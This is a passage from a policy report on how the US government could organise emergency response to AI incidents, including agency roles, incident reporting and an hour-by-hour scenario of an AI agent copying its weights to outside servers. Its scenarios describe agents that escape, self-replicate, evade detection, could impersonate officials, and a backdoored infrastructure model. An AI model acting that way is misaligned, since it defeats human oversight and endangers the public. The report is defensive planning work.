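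Companies would give the centre patterns of suspicious behaviour, high-risk prompts and answers, findings about what their models can do, and evidence of foreign misuse. The government would add classified intelligence about who wants to use AI to cause harm. The centre's staff would analyse both together, run classified tests of models and send warnings to the companies and agencies that needed them.

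Hersman would start with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, where such sharing is weakest. Her model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from several agencies.

The fusion centre would inform an emergency response, but Hersman does not propose that it lead one. She would keep it separate from law enforcement and stop agencies from using companies' information to punish them. Companies would also not hand over logs that identified their users. These limits should make developers more willing to share information, but in scenario B the FBI would still have to ask the developer for the attacker's name.

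Security clearances could limit who can read the centre's full warnings. Hersman expects only a small number of company staff, all US citizens, to have them. Most engineers would depend on less secret versions, which the centre would need to produce quickly.

Hersman did not say where the centre would sit. Rosen and Covino would give a similar role to Clayton's intelligence office, with Commerce's testers contributing what they learn from industry. Rosen and Covino also want a council of vetted outside experts to assess the threat and the response plans once an incident passes a set level of severity. Their council would advise an emergency manager too, so someone else would still have to be the manager.

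### How two agencies could share scenario C

Suppose DHS is the emergency manager, working through CISA, and CAISSI is the standing expert. At 10pm on a Saturday, a developer tells CISA's duty officer that an agent has copied itself to at least three cloud companies. The duty officer calls the FBI and the cloud companies, then wakes the CAISSI scientist on call.

The scientist has to find out how fast the agent can copy itself, what sort of computer it needs, and whether it is likely to notice that someone is watching it. She does not need to manage anyone. By 11pm she reports that the agent can run only on machines with many advanced chips, so CISA can ignore thousands of ordinary servers and ask the cloud companies to check a few hundred large ones.

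At midnight the FBI wants to leave one copy running so that investigators can trace the others. The scientist thinks the agent could find a new way out within an hour. CISA has to weigh the evidence against the risk and try to get the FBI to agree to a plan. If they cannot agree, a White House official can decide.

CISA's emergency work is largely finished once it is confident that the copies are gone, but CAISI should still test whether other developers' models can escape in the same way. That testing could take months, and an agency busy with the next cyberattack would probably neglect it.

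This division of labour would work badly if CAISI had never seen the model, because it might have to ask the developer basic questions during the emergency. No federal rule requires developers to report on models they use only internally, according to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. Rosen and Covino want CAISI to negotiate access to these models. CNAS would go further and extend the testing framework in Trump's June order to cover internal models.

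The same expert could advise a different manager in another scenario. In a biological attack, the FBI and the health department could keep their existing roles while CAISI helped them understand what the chatbot had told the attacker.

### Where the proponents really disagree

Separating the two jobs does not resolve proponents' disagreement about which danger matters most. The June order focuses on hacking, which favours the NSA and CISA. Hersman thinks biology will soon need as much attention. She cites a 2025 study in which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, though the study measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

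An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that a few weeks' warning might have been enough for defenders to prepare for Mythos, but vaccines and stockpiles take far longer, so improvising would be riskier in biology. CNAS's July commentary focuses on loss of control, and OpenAI is particularly concerned about AI that speeds up its own development.

Each of these concerns favours a different expert. Uncertainty about which expert will be needed is a good reason to choose an emergency manager with broad experience, who can change advisers as the danger changes.

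Another dispute is over secrecy. The government classifies its benchmark of models' hacking abilities, which could stop criminals from learning which models to use. In June, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* calls this censorship of a civilian body whose work is meant to benefit the public.

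CSET sees merit in both secrecy and openness. Temporary secrecy about a new ability could give officials time to respond, but openness lets people outside government help, and too much secrecy could make other countries suspicious. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a compromise in which independent research centres that already work for the government would check the classified testing standards.

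An emergency lead would need to be more open than a testing agency. It may have to keep secret the details of how a model breaks into computers, but it should make its name and phone number public. Hospitals also need warnings they can read without a security clearance.

Sources still disagree about whether an agency can lead without a basis in statute. OpenAI, the America First Policy Institute, and Rosen and Covino all want Congress to put CAISI into law. CSET thinks the government could take many useful steps under its existing powers. Both views are reasonable. Presidents have assigned emergency roles by directive before, as Obama did for cyberattacks, so a president could give CAISI the expert role immediately.

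But an office created by one administration is easy for the next to change. Commerce restructured the centre in 2025, and its name changed again in 2026. A statute would make the centre more durable and could protect its funding and independence. An emergency manager needs a statute even more if it is to give companies orders, since a directive cannot create powers that Congress has not granted.

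### The candidates compared

The ratings below are judgements. Those on legal authority have the firmest basis because the laws and directives are public, while those on trust are the least certain because they rest on a few public disputes and company statements. On these ratings, DHS is the best emergency manager and CAISI the best standing expert, with the White House settling disputes.

| Candidate | Technical knowledge of AI | Legal authority | Work around the clock | Trust of developers and the public | Reach across scenarios |
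|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS, with CISA and FEMA | Weak | Strong for coordination; weak for giving companies orders | Strong, but short of staff | Medium | Strong |
| CAISSI | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong with developers; uncertain with the public | Strong as an adviser; weak as a manager |
| NSA and Department of War | Strong on hacking; weaker on biology | Strong abroad; weak at home | Strong | Weak | Strong in A; limited in B and C |
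| FBI | Medium | Strong for investigations | Strong | Medium; weaker with developers in C | Strong in A and B; partial in C |
| White House office | Weak without help from agencies | Medium | Weak over several weeks | Depends heavily on who runs it | Strong for settling disputes |
| Hersman's fusion centre (proposed) | Potentially strong | None yet | Unknown | Potentially strong with developers | Would inform responders, starting with B |

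## What should an AI emergency plan contain?

An AI emergency plan could be short. It should settle in advance the questions that would otherwise take up the first night, such as what counts as an emergency, whom the developer should call and who can get a server disconnected. Researchers have published proposals for most of the parts, and many would need no new law. But the federal government has not published a plan that combines them.

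### The 2024 proposals and what became of them

Much of the debate goes back to Wasil and colleagues, who divided the government's task into detecting a threat, escalating it to officials who can act, and responding. In one of their examples of failed escalation, a junior official hears that a model has dangerous abilities but does not know whom to tell. In another version, the official tells someone senior, who dismisses the warning because they don't see why a model that speeds up AI research could be a threat.

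The table compares their ten recommendations with what is publicly known in early December 2026.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Position now |
|---|---|
| Interview developers' staff regularly about their models | No published programme |
| Staff a hotline with people trained to recognise AI emergencies | No published AI hotline; CISA has a general reporting form |
| Station government auditors inside AI companies | Not adopted; the White House task force wants developers to hire outside auditors by December 31 |
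| Create an AI emergency preparedness office | Not adopted |
| Improve officials' expertise | Partly, through model testing and the planned expert reserve |
| Write plans for specific scenarios, with triggers | No published plan |
| Hold regular drills | A few exercises, but no published federal one on a stolen or escaped model |
| Protect model weights | Partly; the NSA helps developers that want it |
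| Clarify which agency does what | Partly; the June 2026 documents assign many tasks but no emergency lead |
| Work with other countries | Partly; the United States has announced a channel with China for AI incidents |

Most of the progress has been in testing and protecting models. Responders would still lack a written plan and an office responsible for AI emergencies. The states have gone further than the federal government on reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted.

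### When the plan takes effect

Wasil and colleagues suggest that a plan include simple flowcharts, citing the Transportation Department's emergency guidebook as an example. A firefighter who reaches an overturned tanker can look up the number on its side and find out how far away to keep people, without knowing any chemistry. A duty officer at 2am should be able to use an AI plan in a similar way.

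The officer also needs a way to judge how serious the event is. China's guidelines for generative AI services have four levels of severity, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The American cyber plan has six, but its draft criteria leave out the AI model's capabilities.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, could help fill that gap. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on a common scale of hazard levels for AI models, with safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. It resembles the CDC's biosafety levels, which require stronger laboratory protections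 for more dangerous germs. The document names no author or organisation, so its political support is hard to judge.

This scale would rate how dangerous a model is, whereas an emergency plan has to rate an event. Officials could combine a model's hazard level with how far the incident has spread. A highly capable model on one outside server might then get a larger response than a weak model on fifty.

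Somebody would have to rate models beforehand, including those a company uses only internally. Under the framework, federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to their facilities and models, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. An examiner who already knew the engineers could also be very useful in an emergency. But placing examiners inside companies would be a big change from today's voluntary testing, and Congress would probably have to require it.

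A plan that takes effect only after a model escapes would start rather late. In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, a new model makes a company's AI research about ten times faster, and tests suggest that the model may soon be able to hack its way out. The safety team asks to slow down, and the executives refuse. Wasil and colleagues would have the government respond within 48 hours of detecting such warning signs by halting the model's development, securing its weights and bringing together experts on AI and national security. The meeting is easy to plan, but the government may not have the power to halt development of a model used only inside a company.

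### A report within 24 hours

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposed a legal duty to report incidents, starting before a model's release. The developer would first write a "national security case", a structured argument, supported by test results, that the model does not pose a serious danger to national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident.

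Suppose the developer had claimed that its model could not meaningfully help a person with no hacking expertise attack the power grid. If it then found a customer using the model to plan an attack on a substation, the claim would look false, and the developer would have to report it even if no blackout had occurred.

Under this definition, developers must do much of the thinking in advance. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead asks whether an event "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. An engineer on call might find that hard to judge, especially without a cyber expert available.

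Ortega borrowed the approach from other dangerous industries, which report many events that harm nobody. In 2024, for example, an American nuclear utility told regulators that a plant's secondary containment had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested the reactor was about to melt down.

The developer would have to report immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. Nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report, depending on severity. Zhang and colleagues explain that the EU's voluntary code for AI developers allows two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. Five days would be far too long if an AI agent were copying itself.

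Under Ortega's proposal, developers would report to one government agency, perhaps through a phone line staffed around the clock. The first report would briefly describe what happened, its effects and what the developer had done so far. If CISA took these calls, it should also alert the FBI, the NSA and CAISI, so that an overworked developer would not have to make four calls.

Under the proposal, a developer could avoid reporting by making very few claims, so Ortega suggests that the agency review each case. He also doesn't say how strong the evidence must be before it "weakens" a claim, so lawyers could still argue about that during an emergency.

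More seriously, Ortega's regime covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed the OpenAI research system mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Ortega notes that developers could also write national security cases for internal models. After the events of 2026, any reporting duty should include internal models.

### A rule for choosing the lead

Wasil and colleagues wanted agencies to agree on their duties through briefings, exercises and written agreements. A short agreement could put CISA in charge from the first call until it hands over to the agency best suited to protect whatever is in immediate danger. The White House would name one official, and a deputy, to settle disputes.

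An emergency plan should name a single responsible official. Senators Cantwell and Rounds addressed their October letter to two, Jay Clayton and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. That is reasonable for a letter about policy, but in an emergency each recipient might assume that the other was dealing with it.

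The agreement should also limit how long a dispute can last. If the FBI and CISA still disagreed after 30 minutes, for example, either could call the White House official, who would have to decide.

### Requests agreed in advance

Government can contain a danger quickly when it has prepared. Ortega gives the example of September 11, 2001, when the Federal Aviation Administration shut down American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. But the FAA had clear authority over that airspace and its controllers talked to pilots all day, while no agency has that kind of relationship with every cloud company.

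Wasil and colleagues would at least put the contact details of AI companies and computing providers in the plan. A more useful plan would also include drafts of the requests the government would send them. CISA and each large cloud company could agree on a standard form that identifies the suspect server, summarises the evidence and asks the company to save a copy of the server's memory before disconnecting it. The company's lawyers could approve the wording before an emergency.

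The form would need a reliable way to verify its sender. Otherwise a criminal, or perhaps the escaped agent, could pose as CISA and have a hospital's servers disconnected.

Developers need prearranged steps too, from cancelling one agent's passwords to stopping every copy of a model. The plan should name the defence official who can approve switching off copies the military depends on.

All of this assumes that companies cooperate. Until Congress passes something like the AI Kill Switch Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*), the plan would need to list the existing powers most likely to work against a company that refuses.

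### Experts who are ready to serve

The plan also needs a way to bring in people who understand frontier models, most of whom work outside government. The fullest study of how to do this is *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, November 2025), which the Institute for Law & AI produced with two other research groups.

The report describes seven crises that could happen within two to five years. In one, a company's model combines public information and works out secret details of American spy satellites. In another, a military warning system sends alerts based on unreliable data and bypasses a rule that two analysts must check them. In a third, a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model that helps run critical infrastructure, and operators cannot simply switch the model off because they depend on it. In a fourth, hackers steal a model that is good at biological design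 and put its weights online.

A fifth crisis closely resembles scenario C. An American intelligence agency builds an agent for espionage and gives it access to its own weights, so that it can operate abroad without anyone tracing it to the United States. The agent escapes during a test and looks for computing power in the United States, Europe, Russia and China. The outside experts would identify patterns in its behaviour, so that companies could recognise it and cut off its computers and money even when it imitated ordinary customers.

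As this case shows, the developer may be a government agency. The emergency number would then have to accept secret calls from inside government, and the agency that lost the agent might be very reluctant to call.

The Institute for Law & AI report found three promising ways to hire such people, each with a significant drawback:

- Temporary assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act let the government share the cost with an expert's employer, but for-profit companies are not eligible.
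- Agencies can appoint experts from companies as consultants, but consultants cannot do work that regular employees already do.
- "Schedule A" appointments allow a wider range of work, but have no system for sharing the cost with an employer.

Hiring through these routes still takes months, and so does getting a Secret clearance. Only US citizens can get one, which excludes many of the AI experts in America. Past drug use can disqualify or discourage others. Experts who own shares in an AI company may also have a conflict of interest, and most would not want to sell their shares for a few weeks of government work.

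O'Brien and colleagues recommend six changes. The most ambitious, and the only one they think might be enough by itself, is a national AI reserve corps. It would choose experts and arrange their security clearances in advance, train them together, and give them pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The expert reserve that NSPM-11 calls for could become such a corps if OPM recruits people and arranges their clearances.

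The other changes are smaller. Agencies would list the AI experts they already employ, which would be cheap and could begin now. They would also sign "zero-hour" contracts that keep outside specialists on retainer until the government needs them. Congress or OPM would create a hiring authority for AI security crises, and agencies would speed up clearances and employ recruiters who know enough about AI to choose the right people.

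### The public and other governments

None of Wasil and colleagues' ten recommendations covers what to tell the public, though a bad announcement could do damage. The plan should name one spokesperson and include a draft first statement that tells people what to do, even if they don't need to do anything. The plan should also prevent officials from describing a technique that others could copy. Players in one RAND exercise feared that AI agents had already compromised communications networks, so the spokesperson would need a backup such as broadcast radio.

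Wasil and colleagues recommended agreeing on "red lines" with other countries and building a way to communicate with them quickly. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. China probably understands the purpose of these measures, because its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 already lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

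The channel could be very valuable if copies of an American model reached Chinese servers, but American officials would need to decide beforehand what they were willing to say. A description detailed enough to help China find the copies might also help it keep one, or reveal what the model could do. The call would be even more awkward if the model were a spying tool.

### Review afterwards

Ortega proposes letting the agency examine the model and the developer's records after an incident to find the root cause. The agency could then require improvements from every relevant developer, including those that had no incident. Nuclear regulators have similar powers. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, they began a research programme that led to new fire rules in 1980. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they placed resident inspectors at every plant.

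Five years would be much too slow for AI. The reviewers should warn other developers as soon as they understand how an agent escaped, even if the final report takes months. They should also review the government's response, and the people who ran that response should not lead the review.

### Scenario C, hour by hour

Suppose that at 8:00 p.m. on a Saturday, a monitor at an AI company reports that a research agent has sent a very large file to a rented server. The table uses invented times to show how a one-page plan could guide the response.

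| Time | Decision | What the plan provides |
|---|---|---|
| 8:40pm | An engineer confirms that a copy is running outside. Is this an emergency? | The trigger: a model has copied its weights to an outside machine, so nobody has to prove harm |
| 8:45pm | Whom should the company call? | One number, which CISA's duty officer answers |
| 8:55pm | Who leads? | Computers are in immediate danger, so CISA keeps the lead and alerts the FBI, the NSA and CAISSI |
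| 9:10pm | How large should the response be? | The model's hazard level and the number of copies put it near the top of the scale, so CISA wakes the White House official |
| 9:20pm | What should the cloud company do? | The standard request: save the server's memory, then disconnect it |
| 10:30pm | CISA finds copies at two more companies, and the FBI wants to leave one running. Who decides? | CISA; if the FBI still objects after 30 minutes, the White House official |
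| Midnight | Who can work out how to recognise the remaining copies? | Reserve experts who already have clearances, working with the developer |
| 2:00am | A copy appears on a server in China. Whom should officials contact? | The incident channel, using a description that officials have approved in advance |
| 6:00am | What should the public hear? | One spokesperson adapts the draft statement |
| Wednesday | Is it over? | The lead ends the response after an agreed period with no new copies, and the review begins |

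The plan would save the most time in the first hour. Without the trigger, the company's executives might spend Saturday night debating whether to call the government about one copy on one server. Without one designated recipient, they might call the FBI while their security staff filled in a CISA form.

The decision at 9:10pm is the most likely to go wrong. If no outsider had tested the model, CISA would have no hazard level for it and would have to rely on the developer's opinion. The plan could require officials to assume a high level until CAISI showed otherwise. This would sometimes lead to an unnecessary phone call at night, but that would do little harm.

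The plan can get requests to people sooner, but it cannot make them cooperate. The 2:00am call to China might achieve nothing. The cloud request could fail if the agent had rented a server from a small company that had never heard of the arrangement. CISA would then have to explain the situation from scratch, though it could at least send a form that other companies had accepted.

### Objections and replies

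O'Brien and colleagues argue that keeping hundreds of AI specialists on the permanent staff at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive, and that government pay limits would probably make it impossible. This is their main argument for a reserve, since the government would pay for most of the experts' time only when it needed them. A reserve would still require money for training, clearances and retainers. The contact list, the trigger and the rule for choosing a lead would cost very little, so cost is not a good reason to delay them.

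Developers' better objection is that reports could leak. A detailed account of how an agent escaped, or how somebody got past a model's safeguards, could help the next attacker. A central collection of such reports would attract spies. Companies also worry about trade secrets and lawsuits.

The government could reduce the risk from leaks by keeping the first report short. CISA doesn't need a working jailbreak to start making calls, and the developer could give the technical details later to a few people with security clearances. To ease fears about lawsuits, Congress could copy the EU code's principle that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Some reports would probably still leak. But if developers report nothing, several could suffer the same failure without being able to warn each other.

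Critics can also point to emergency plans that nobody rehearsed, including the health department's plans for evacuating Americans during a pandemic. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills, and O'Brien and colleagues propose training reservists together. Congress could also make the plan expire unless agencies had practised it in the past year. Even without a full exercise, an inspector could check who answers the emergency number by calling it late on a Saturday.

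The hardest objection to answer is that officials will plan for the wrong event. Institute for Law & AI researchers accept that the next crisis may not match any of their seven scenarios, so they prefer a flexible pool of experts to a team hired for particular cases. Much of the rest of the plan would also work in an unexpected crisis. The phone number and the rule for settling disputes would work equally well for a stolen model or a chatbot that helped a terrorist.

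The triggers and the cloud requests are more likely to fail in an unforeseen event, because somebody has to write them with particular events in mind. A duty officer should be able to start the plan on their own judgement when an event fits no trigger, and a more senior official could cancel it an hour later.
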